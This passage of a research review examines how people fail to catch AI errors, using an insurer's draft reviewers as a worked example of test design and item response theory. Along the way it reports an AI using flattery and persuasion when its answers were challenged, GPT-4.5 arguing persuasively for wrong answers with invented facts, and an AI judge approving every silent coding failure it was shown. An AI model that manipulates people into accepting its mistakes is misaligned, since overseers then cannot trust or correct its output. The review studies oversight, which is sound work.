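Some of the clearest data come from trading software. Wang, Wang and He (2026), in *MintEval*, asked AI models to turn traders' informal instructions into programs, then ran each program on the same market data as a correct one. A program failed visibly if it crashed, ran out of time or tried to use future prices. It failed silently if it ran normally but matched the correct program less than 90% of the time when either was trading. These are the results for 200 tasks:

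| Model | Failed visibly | Failed silently | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 27.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5% | 71% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.5% | 82% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 36.5% | 61.5% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 67% | 33% | 33% |

The strongest model failed least often, but a reviewer would have had to look for every one of its failures. Reading the code may not be enough to find them. Wang and colleagues had another AI model judge whether programs by Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini followed the instructions. It rejected all seven programs that implemented a completely different strategy, but approved all 175 silent failures it was given.

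Stronger models don't always fail more silently. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models try to fix 50 software bugs five times each, and counted a failure as silent if the model submitted a fix on all five attempts and none worked. Silent failures made up 80% of Llama 4's failed attempts, 68% of GPT-5's, 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Llama 4 was the weakest of the four and Claude the strongest. Gemini's share was low partly because it often gave up without submitting anything, so the share depends on a model's readiness to guess as well as its ability.

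Better models may also make fewer errors, leaving reviewers less to catch. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had newer models answer 2,000 messages that people had sent to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. An AI annotator judged that 41.7% of the original answers and under 10% of the new ones had failed. The types of failure were similar, and most were still of a kind that users had let pass without comment. But no users saw the new answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have spotted the mistakes.

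Two studies in which AI models did the checking bear more directly on detection. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that whether models recognized another model's wrong answer depended strongly on the ability of the model that wrote it. It cites research in which stronger models' errors shifted from basic miscalculations to more sophisticated reasoning faults. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), AI raters used models' explanations to judge whether their answers were right. The most accurate models' explanations tended to be among the least helpful, mainly when the answer was wrong.

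The closest evidence about people measures how well they recognize AI writing, not how well they catch its errors. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people two answers to a question about a short story, one written by a person and one by an AI. People's d′ for picking the AI's answer was 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5, and their d′ for picking the human's answer was 1.10 and 0.27. The newer model's writing was harder to recognize, so it is plausible that its mistakes would also stand out less.

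None of these studies compared how many errors people catch in an older model's output and in a newer one's. Together they make it likely that some errors are getting harder to spot, but they don't show how much harder in the insurer's own drafts, which the insurer has to measure itself.

### Testing old and current errors side by side

The insurer can extend its tests in four steps:

1. **Keep the fixed error set.** The insurer goes on using its four test versions unchanged.
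2. **Add current errors at every wave.** Experts check a random sample of drafts from the AI version then in use and collect the errors they find. Each reviewer gets ten of these, mixed with 30 correct drafts from the same version. Without the correct drafts, reviewers could learn that anything in the new style is wrong.
3. **Give both sets to the solo group.** The solo group's results show how much harder the current errors are for people whose checking has not changed through AI use.
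4. **Test newly recruited reviewers with little AI experience.** The insurer gives the old errors to one batch of recruits at month 0 and to a similar batch at month 12. If both catch the same share, the old errors are probably as hard for a newcomer as they were at the start.

The insurer must collect current errors by the same method every time, because the choice of material can strongly affect the results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people agreed with 78.2% of an AI's wrong answers but only 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers attributed this to having chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot. If the insurer's writers looked for especially subtle errors at month 12, they would create the change they were trying to measure.

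For the same reason, the insurer should not use a pilot to adjust the difficulty of current errors. It aimed for a detection rate of about 80% when it built the fixed set. If it adjusted each new set to the same level, the AI's errors would never seem to get harder to spot.

Ten current errors in total would also be too few. If detection rates for individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average difficulty of ten errors would have a standard error of about 6 points, compared with about 3 points for 40. The insurer could collect 40 errors and give each reviewer a different ten. If the AI gets 5% of drafts wrong, experts would have to check about 800 to find 40 errors. At 1%, they would have to check about 4,000, and the insurer might prefer to settle for fewer.

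### Splitting a 30-point fall

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of both kinds of error at month 0. Leaving practice effects aside, the results a year later might look like this:

| | Fixed errors | Current errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups, month 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Solo group, month 12 | 60% | 42% |
| AI users, month 12 | 50% | 30% |

AI users catch 30% of current errors, half the share they caught a year earlier. The 30-point fall has three parts:

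- **Reviewer decline: 60 − 50 = 10 points.** AI users do worse on the same errors as before, while the solo group does not.
- **Harder errors: 60 − 42 = 18 points.** The solo group does as well as ever on the old errors but worse on the current ones.
- **The combination: 30 − 10 − 18 = 2 points.** AI users are 10 points behind the solo group on the fixed errors but 12 points behind on the current ones.

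If the insurer tested only current errors, it could blame its reviewers for the whole drop. Testing only the fixed set would reveal the reviewers' decline but not that 70% of current errors now get past its AI users. Retraining might recover the 10 points lost to reviewer decline. For the 18 points lost because errors are harder to spot, the insurer may need to give reviewers more time, have the AI cite the documents it relied on, or add a second check.

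The 2-point combination could easily be due to chance. Its standard error is about 4 points, given 40 reviewers in each group and 20 fixed errors and 10 current ones per reviewer.

### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

Percentage points are a poor unit for separating reviewer decline from harder errors, because the same loss of ability lowers detection by different amounts on different errors. A loss that lowers detection of one error from 60% to 50% would lower detection of an easy error from 95% to only 93%, and of a very hard one from 10% to 7%.

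Item response theory deals with this by estimating people's ability and the difficulty of test questions on a common scale. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A reviewer whose ability equals an error's difficulty has a 50% chance of catching it. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 88% if it is two units higher. The units are called logits, and rearranging the formula gives the difference from the detection rate:

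ability − difficulty = ln[P / (1 − P)]

In the model, the chance of catching an error depends only on the difference between the reviewer's ability and the error's difficulty. When AI users catch 30% of current errors, their ability is 0.85 logits below the errors' difficulty. Their ability might have fallen from 0.41 to 0 while the errors have a difficulty of 0.85, or it might still be 0.41 while the errors have a difficulty of 1.26. Both explanations predict the same 30% catch rate, so more data on current errors alone cannot distinguish them.

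Shared errors solve this problem. Educational testers call them anchor items and use them to put different versions of an exam on one scale. Peh and colleagues recommend the same for tests in which candidates use AI, since they regard any change of the AI model or its instructions as a new version of the test. The insurer can set the average difficulty of its fixed errors to 0 at every wave and calculate the rest:

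1. At month 0, reviewers catch 60% of the fixed errors, so their ability is ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41.
2. At month 12, the solo group still has an ability of 0.41. The AI users catch 50%, so theirs is 0.
3. The solo group catches 42% of the current errors, which puts its ability 0.32 below their difficulty. The difficulty is therefore 0.41 + 0.32 = 0.73.
4. The AI users' 30% gives a difficulty of 0 + 0.85 = 0.85.

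The Rasch model assumes that an error is equally difficult for everyone, so the last two figures should match. They differ by 0.12, which is the combination again. If the true difficulty were 0.73, the model would predict that AI users catch 33% of current errors instead of 30%.

On this scale, reviewer decline accounts for 32% of the fall, harder errors for 58% and the combination for 10%. The shares in percentage points were 33%, 60% and 7%. The two scales nearly agree here because all the detection rates are between 30% and 60%, but they can differ a lot outside that range. Suppose reviewers start at 73%, then lose one logit of ability while errors become two logits harder. The loss of ability alone would lower detection by 23 points and the harder errors alone by 46, for a total of 69, but together they lower it by 61, to 12%. In percentage points, the 8-point difference would be counted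 as an interaction even though neither change affected the other.

The insurer should fit the model to each reviewer's response to each error, because taking the logit of a group average, as in the steps above, is only an approximation when reviewers differ in ability. The insurer also needs to check two of the model's assumptions.

The simple model assumes that every error separates strong reviewers from weak ones equally well. Peh and colleagues describe a fuller model that multiplies the difference between a person's ability and a question's difficulty by a separate number for each question. If even excellent reviewers mostly miss the newest errors, that number will be low for those errors, and the simple model will misjudge how those errors affect different reviewers.

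The other assumption is that a change in how many errors reviewers catch reflects a change in their ability. The Rasch model doesn't account for false alarms, so reviewers who object less often will seem to have become less able. The insurer should also calculate d′ separately for each set, using correct drafts from the same AI version to measure false alarms.

### When fixed errors stop being a fair test

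People may remember errors they have seen. Radiologists face this problem when they read the same scans twice, and *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* notes that the risk depends on the design of the study. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, radiologists waited more than six months between readings, because an earlier study had found that they clearly recognized images they had seen shortly before.

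Recognizing a repeated case may not always raise a reviewer's score. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists judged the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart, and their average AUC was 0.73 the first time and 0.72 the second. But they were giving first impressions, and a reviewer who has spent 15 minutes working out that river water flooded a customer's basement is more likely to remember the case than they were.

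The insurer's rotation prevents anyone from seeing the same fixed error twice, but reviewers can still tell each other about the errors. Peh and colleagues warn that a question no longer measures the same thing once it has circulated among candidates. To detect leaks, the insurer could prepare 20 extra errors, pilot them with the others and withhold them until month 12. If the solo group then catches 70% of the errors already in use but only 60% of equally difficult reserve errors, the old ones have probably leaked. As another check, the insurer could test recruits before they join a team, when they can't have heard about the errors from colleagues.

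Sometimes only one error changes in difficulty. News reports about rejected flood claims might raise detection of a missing flood exclusion from 55% to 85%, while the other errors stay as hard as before. Exam designers look for questions that are unusually easy for one of two groups whose members have similar overall scores, and the insurer can compare waves in the same way. It should then stop using the flood error as an anchor. But if all the fixed errors become easier together, the Rasch model will show a rise in ability, and the insurer can discover the mistake only from the reserve errors or the recruits.

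A fixed set of errors also becomes outdated. In January, the AI may confuse burst pipes with river water. By December, it may have stopped doing that but started applying clauses from the wrong edition of a policy. Changing the AI's instructions alone can have a large effect. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tested AI-written programs for processing data and found silent failures in 16.7% of cases with Claude Opus 5 and 7.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a paragraph that warned the models about late, repeated or out-of-order data eliminated these failures in the sample. The insurer should therefore record changes to the AI's instructions as well as new versions of the model.

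One remedy is to replace a quarter of the fixed set at each wave and use the rest to link that wave to the one before. This keeps the test more realistic, but each link adds uncertainty. If each link has a standard error of 0.1 logits and the links are independent, three links together have a standard error of 0.17 logits, which is large compared with a decline of 0.41.

A set of finished drafts also can't show how reviewers cope when the AI defends its mistakes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which an AI increasingly tried persuasion techniques such as flattery as consultants challenged its answers. If the insurer's reviewers can discuss a draft with the AI at work, a separate exercise should test whether they stick to a correct objection.

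### Losing old cues and learning new ones

Experience with AI might make people worse at catching old errors but better at catching new ones. A reviewer whose AI no longer makes arithmetic mistakes may stop checking the sums and start checking which edition of the policy the draft cites. The results at month 12 could then look like this:

| | Fixed errors | Current errors |
|---|---|---|
| Solo group | 60% | 42% |
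| AI users | 50% | 48% |

These reviewers are now better than the solo group at catching the errors their AI makes, though the fixed set alone would suggest that AI use had harmed them. A single estimate of ability can't describe both changes, so the insurer should estimate ability separately for each kind of error. This requires several examples of each kind in both sets.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, the cues that distinguished AI answers from people's changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's, and participants correctly took length as a sign of AI writing. With GPT-5, length became much less informative, while punctuation and typing errors became more so. A statistical model using such features could still identify the source of 92.5% of the answers, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4, but people made only modest use of the new cues. If the same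 is true of AI errors, they may have become harder to spot partly because reviewers have not yet learned what to look for, and training could help.

People who often used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answers but not human ones. Chatbot use made no clear difference with GPT-4's answers. Experience may teach people new cues, or people who are good at spotting AI writing may also use chatbots more.

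Losing a cue matters if the AI again makes the errors that the cue helped reviewers spot. Reviewers who stop checking sums save time as long as the AI calculates correctly, but an update or a change of supplier could bring the old mistakes back. The insurer should keep testing reviewers on at least the most costly old errors, even after its AI stops making them.

### What a comparison group adds

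Without the solo group, the insurer would know that its AI users had become worse on the fixed set, but not whether AI use was responsible. It also couldn't interpret their 20-point gap between fixed and current errors at month 12. In the original example, the solo group had an 18-point gap, so the current errors were harder for both groups. If the solo group had instead caught 55% of the current errors, its gap would have been only 5 points. The other 15 points of the AI users' gap would have been specific to them, perhaps because they had come to trust the new version's more polished reasoning.

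New recruits can partly replace a solo group if everyone at the company already uses the AI. If, for example, they catch 50% of the fixed errors and 32% of the current ones, the current errors are 0.75 logits harder for them, close to the solo group's 0.73. The recruits don't have to be as good as experienced reviewers, but the comparison assumes that the current errors are harder by the same amount for both groups. It also can't show what caused the experienced reviewers' decline on the fixed set, because the recruits weren't at the company during that year.

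Even a solo group may miss current errors because the errors are unfamiliar rather than hard to spot, since its members have never worked with the new version of the AI. The insurer could show a random half of the group examples of the new version's typical mistakes shortly before the month 12 test. If that half caught 52% of the current errors and the other half caught 42%, at least 10 of the 18 points would come from unfamiliarity, which a short briefing could fix.

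## What experiments on a single occasion have found

Most experiments on wrong AI output last a single session. They can show how many errors people miss and who misses the most, but how harmful the wrong output appears depends heavily on what researchers compare it with.

### Wrong advice compared with right advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

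| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice, and separating them requires readings made with no suggestion. Suppose the insurer's reviewers decide 80% of claims correctly when the AI's draft is right and 45% when it is wrong, a gap of 35 points. If they would get 70% right with no draft, right drafts raise their accuracy by 10 points and wrong drafts lower it by 25. If they would get only 50% right with no draft, right drafts raise it by 30 points and wrong drafts lower it by 5.

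The comparison also assumes that the cases with wrong advice are no harder than the others. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested this with 21 images of eardrums, three of which came with a wrong diagnosis from a fictitious AI. Doctors and medical students did worse on those three images even before they saw any advice, and the advice then widened the gap.

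A randomized trial of physicians who had received AI training has the same limitation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians exposed to wrong recommendations from a language model with physicians exposed to error-free ones. Consulting the model was voluntary. Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that the error-free group scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy and the other group scored 14 points lower. For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points.

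Both groups in the trial had the AI, so the 14-point difference that Patel attributes to "AI exposure" shows only that trained physicians do worse with bad advice than with good advice. Without a group that had no AI, the trial can't show whether they would have done better with no advice. It also can't show how much the training helped, because every physician had been trained.

### Wrong advice compared with no advice

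Some experiments include a baseline. Kücking and colleagues (2026) studied 223 health professionals making simulated diagnoses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this study, wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold increase is presumably in the odds, since someone who is already right half the time can't become ten times as likely to be right. Multiplying their odds by ten would raise their accuracy from 50% to 91%.

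In two other studies, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions with advice from a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses by 13 to 17 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 24 points. The doctors became slightly more confident after the wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), which used X-ray images, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or 9.6 among students. The studies used different cases and forms of advice, so it is hard to say why wrong advice lowered accuracy so much more in the earlier one.

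Without a baseline, researchers can mistake doctors' own errors for blind trust in AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) looked at consultations in which the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Doctors who saw the AI's suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for doctors who could not see them. Most of these mistakes were ones that doctors tended to make anyway, and the additional 16.5 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

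An insurer would make the same mistake if it treated every missed AI error as a sign of over-reliance. A claim confusing enough to mislead the AI will often mislead a person working alone too.

Wrong AI advice may do some of its harm by changing how people look at a case. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. The radiologists also looked at those cases less often and for less time. Looking less at a case is a different failure from seeing the evidence and deferring to the AI, so warning people to be skeptical of the AI's conclusions might not prevent it.

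### Faulty drafts that physicians sent to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much closer to the insurance reviewers' work. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes, 20 primary care physicians received 18 messages from simulated patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the faults:

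- a misspelled medication name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Only five physicians dealt with the ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

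Biro and colleagues scored only whether the error was gone from the final message, so a physician who felt uneasy about a draft but sent it unchanged counted as having missed the error. Their results also suggest that the number of edits is a poor measure of checking. Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged, but at least 65% left the error in, so at least 20% edited each draft without removing the error. An insurer that monitored how often its reviewers edit drafts would count those edits as checking.

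The experiment included only 20 physicians, so its results for single errors are very rough. The true share of similar physicians who would catch the ketoacidosis could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The experiment also had no group replying without AI. Some physicians might have overlooked the ketoacidosis in the patient's message even without a draft, though it seems less likely that many would have written the outdated vaccine advice on their own.

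### People who stop saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether a draft is right could pass it to a specialist, but only if they realize that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so the model nearly always gave a made-up answer.

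In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Three further experiments paid some participants $0.10 for each correct answer and took away $0.10 for each wrong one. These are the results of the first experiment that reminded people of the payments at every question (the shares of wrong answers follow from the other two columns):

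| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

At these rates, people paid for accuracy would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. They asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people who weren't paid for accuracy. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people still almost never declined. Only one experiment had people rate their confidence. Among those not paid for accuracy, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

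Marcoccia and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so those with AI should have known as much about films as those without. The group with AI got far fewer answers right, which means some of them got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without it. This happened within minutes, too quickly for anyone to have lost knowledge.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had no easy way to find that out. Someone whose everyday chatbot usually gets such questions right had a reason to trust this one, and several newer models the researchers tried often answered the easier film questions correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people would stop declining to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

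Declining to answer also differs from catching an error, because a person who says "I don't know" when working without AI has noticed a gap in their own knowledge rather than a fault in somebody else's answer. The insurer could add a "refer to a specialist" button to its tests and count those responses separately. If AI users referred 15% of faulty drafts at month 0 and 3% at month 12, more errors could reach customers even if the users still corrected the same share of drafts on their own.

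Shaw and Nave (2026) call a closely related result "cognitive surrender". They secretly varied an AI's accuracy. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. Shaw and Nave scored answers only as right or wrong, so they could not distinguish a person who would have admitted ignorance from one who would have answered correctly.

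### Assistants that are wrong every time

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that whether people stop following an assistant that keeps getting things wrong depends on whether anyone tells them the right answers.

In their largest experiment reported in detail, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability, logic and facts. The students then received AI advice on five of the questions. Half the groups could discuss the question with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible. The others saw only a one-line hint. For the first four questions, the advice was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it was always wrong and contradicted a correct answer the student had given. Students' confidence in those correct answers averaged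 95%.

| Share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad assistant, though it still talked about a fifth of them out of an answer they had been nearly sure of. Without feedback, they were no less likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row than one that had been right. (The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.)

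An earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, also without feedback, suggests that people can doubt an assistant and still take its advice. Students rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But on the final question, 89% adopted the bad assistant's answer, compared with 90% for the good one. The students were unsure about that question and the advice on it was right about half the time, so these percentages don't measure how often students missed errors.

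Students' trust in the assistant was high from the first conversation and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected trust to build up as the assistant proved reliable. Insurance reviewers mostly work without feedback, as some of the students did, so a year of working with a poor AI might not make them any warier.

The experiment probably exaggerates how persuasive an ordinary AI error is. GPT-4.5 was allowed to invent facts, and its messages were meant to change people's minds, whereas an AI's misreading of a claim file usually isn't meant to persuade anyone. The hints are more like a draft that is simply wrong, and far fewer students followed them. But when a reviewer questions a draft and the AI defends it fluently, the situation is more like the conversations.

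### How much expertise helps

In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, when the AI suggested the wrong category, very experienced radiologists gave the right one more than twice as often as inexperienced radiologists, but they were still wrong more than half the time. When the AI's suggestion was right, all three experience groups were almost equally accurate, so a test using only correct suggestions would have missed the difference.

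Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a larger benefit from more training. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. Advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

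Advanced residents also gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while early-stage residents gave them a 3. The advanced residents evidently knew enough to see that these estimates didn't fit the findings. But the estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and even advanced residents might have missed smaller errors.

Experience seems to help people avoid being misled by an AI's false alarms as well as by its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both times.

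These groups are very small (three readers at each level in the aneurysm study), but their results agree, and programming skill also helped people fix silent errors in *Looks Fine to Me*. In all these cases, the helpful expertise was in the task itself. It is less clear whether training in AI adds much, since the physicians in the randomized trial had such training and the wrong advice still misled them.

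If expertise protects people from missing AI errors, losing practice could plausibly expose them, but a beginner is not a good model of an expert who has stopped practicing. The early-stage residents had never learned some of what the advanced ones knew. An insurance reviewer with ten years' experience may still remember the flood exclusion after a year of working with AI drafts, or may need only a brief reminder.

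### Why the miss rates differ so much

The share of errors that people missed ranges from about a tenth to nearly nine tenths:

| Experiment | Type of error | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | What counted as a miss | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong category | 30% after the first ten | Any wrong category | 55–80%, by experience |
| Biro and colleagues | False statements and omissions in a draft | 22% | Error still in the message sent | 67% |
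| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Wrong risk estimate | About half | Wrong next step | 11–55%, by experience |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, table above | Invented answer | Nearly all | Wrong answer given | 76–87% |
| Jones and colleagues, conversations without feedback | Argument for a wrong answer | 20% or 100% | Switching from right to wrong | 38–48% |

The scoring rules account for some of this range. In the first row, a radiologist who rejected the AI's category but chose another wrong one counts as a miss, even though they noticed something was off. In the last row, everyone had given the right answer before seeing the advice, so nobody missed the error because they lacked the knowledge. Most people given the film questions, by contrast, didn't know the answers beforehand.

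None of these experiments reproduced the conditions of a job in which 5% of drafts are wrong. Errors were at least four times as common, and people tend to miss more of them when they are rare. The film questions and persuasive conversations were also designed to make following the AI easy. The first difference would lead people to miss fewer errors in the experiments than on the job, and the second would lead them to miss more, so an average of the five rows would not predict how many errors the insurer's reviewers miss.

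The miss rate in Biro's study also doesn't measure how often physicians needlessly rewrote good drafts, so we can't tell from it whether they failed to notice errors or were generally reluctant to change anything.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, treats simulated reading experiments, and trials that lack the necessary comparison, as sources of hypotheses rather than demonstrations of harm. By that standard, the size of the effect in clinics remains unknown. But it is hard to dispute that many people miss many AI errors, because experiments have found this among radiologists, family doctors, students and online participants, and with errors ranging from a wrong number to a missing diagnosis. The older experiments are still reasonably informative. Dratsch and colleagues used suggestions that did not come from a working AI, so better models don't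 make their result obsolete, though radiologists' attitudes to AI may have changed since 2023.

### One session cannot show a decline

None of these experiments tested people before and after a long period of AI use, so the low scores are not evidence of deskilling. Comparing heavy and light users on the same day wouldn't establish a decline either, even though many participants had presumably used chatbots for years. If heavy users missed more errors, their AI use might be the cause, or people who dislike checking may turn to AI more.

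Single-session results help with planning a longer study because they show that wrong advice can lower accuracy from the first hour. Suppose the insurer's reviewers decide 80% of difficult claims correctly on their own. On their first day with AI, they decide 60% of similar claims correctly when its draft is wrong, and after a year, 55%. A study that compared their unaided score before they started using AI with their score on faulty drafts a year later would report a 25-point loss. But 20 of those points appeared on the first day, before anyone could have forgotten anything, so only the other 5 could reflect a decline over the year.

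## What studies that follow people over time have found

Few studies have followed AI users for weeks or longer, and the best-known ones did not test whether people got worse at catching AI errors. Most measured how well people worked without the AI, and one asked people how confident they felt about checking answers.

### Four weeks of judging news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each item was a headline with an image, and the fakes were AI-generated. Every session had three parts:

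1. Participants judged four items alone, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds each, then judged them again. The chatbot, built on GPT-4o with web search, tried to persuade anyone who had been wrong.
3. They judged four new items alone.

Rani and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items in the third part was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. They conclude that AI help may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation.

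Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, or 26 points over the month, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. This looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a greater readiness to believe the news, which should also have raised accuracy on real items unless people were already accepting nearly all of them.

But the study had no group that judged the items without ever using the chatbot, a limitation Rani and colleagues acknowledge. Scores could have fallen without any effect of AI if participants were bored by the third session, or if the fakes in week 4 were harder than those in week 0. Dropout is less of a concern because the analysis compares the same people over time. Of the 105 who started, 28 left and 10 failed attention checks, and the 67 analyzed completed all three sessions.

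The decline was smaller at the start of each session, before people talked to the chatbot. Accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point loss to a 1.7-point gain. Rani and colleagues suggest that people were tired or briefly dependent right after using the chatbot and partly recovered between sessions.

It is plausible that accuracy falls faster when people have just used the chatbot, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points every two weeks when they had just used it and by 3.5 points when they had not, each with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the two estimates are independent, the 4.2-point difference has a standard error of 3.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Still, the insurer should test its reviewers before the day's work begins, because a morning of checking drafts might lower AI users'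 scores for that day only.

None of these results show whether people catch an AI's errors. Rani and colleagues first ran the chatbot on 55 news items and removed the six it misjudged, so participants had few if any of its mistakes to catch. People who started with the right answer kept it in 98.7% of conversations, but they had the chatbot's support. A keyword count of the conversations also showed people agreeing with the chatbot more over time (28.5% in week 4, up from 20.9%). Rani and colleagues see this as a sign of growing reliance, but it is reasonable to agree more with an assistant that is nearly always right.

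If the researchers had left the six items in, they could have checked whether people also agreed more readily when the chatbot was wrong. Each participant discussed 12 items in total and would have seen about one of the six. That makes roughly 88 chances to catch an error across the study, or 29 per session, which is too few to detect anything but a very large decline.

Participants' own impressions would not have revealed that the group's average accuracy was falling over the month. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as having doubted the chatbot at first and then grown more confident in it. One of them said in week 4 that the chatbot had taught them to identify true information.

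### Six months of working with ChatGPT

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over about six months. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. At each wave, participants also got four mathematics problems, which they could solve with or without ChatGPT.

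The abstract reports a "systematic accuracy decline" from 95.2% to 47.8%, which a reader could easily mistake for a decline over the six months. In fact, these are the scores on the easiest and hardest problems in the third wave. The results over time look quite different:

| Correct answers | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple percentage | 100% | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Right-angled triangle | 85.0% | 95.5% | 81.0% |
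| Probability of two draws | 65.0% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Maximizing profit under constraints | 50.0% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| All answers | 75.0% | 76.1% | 72.3% |

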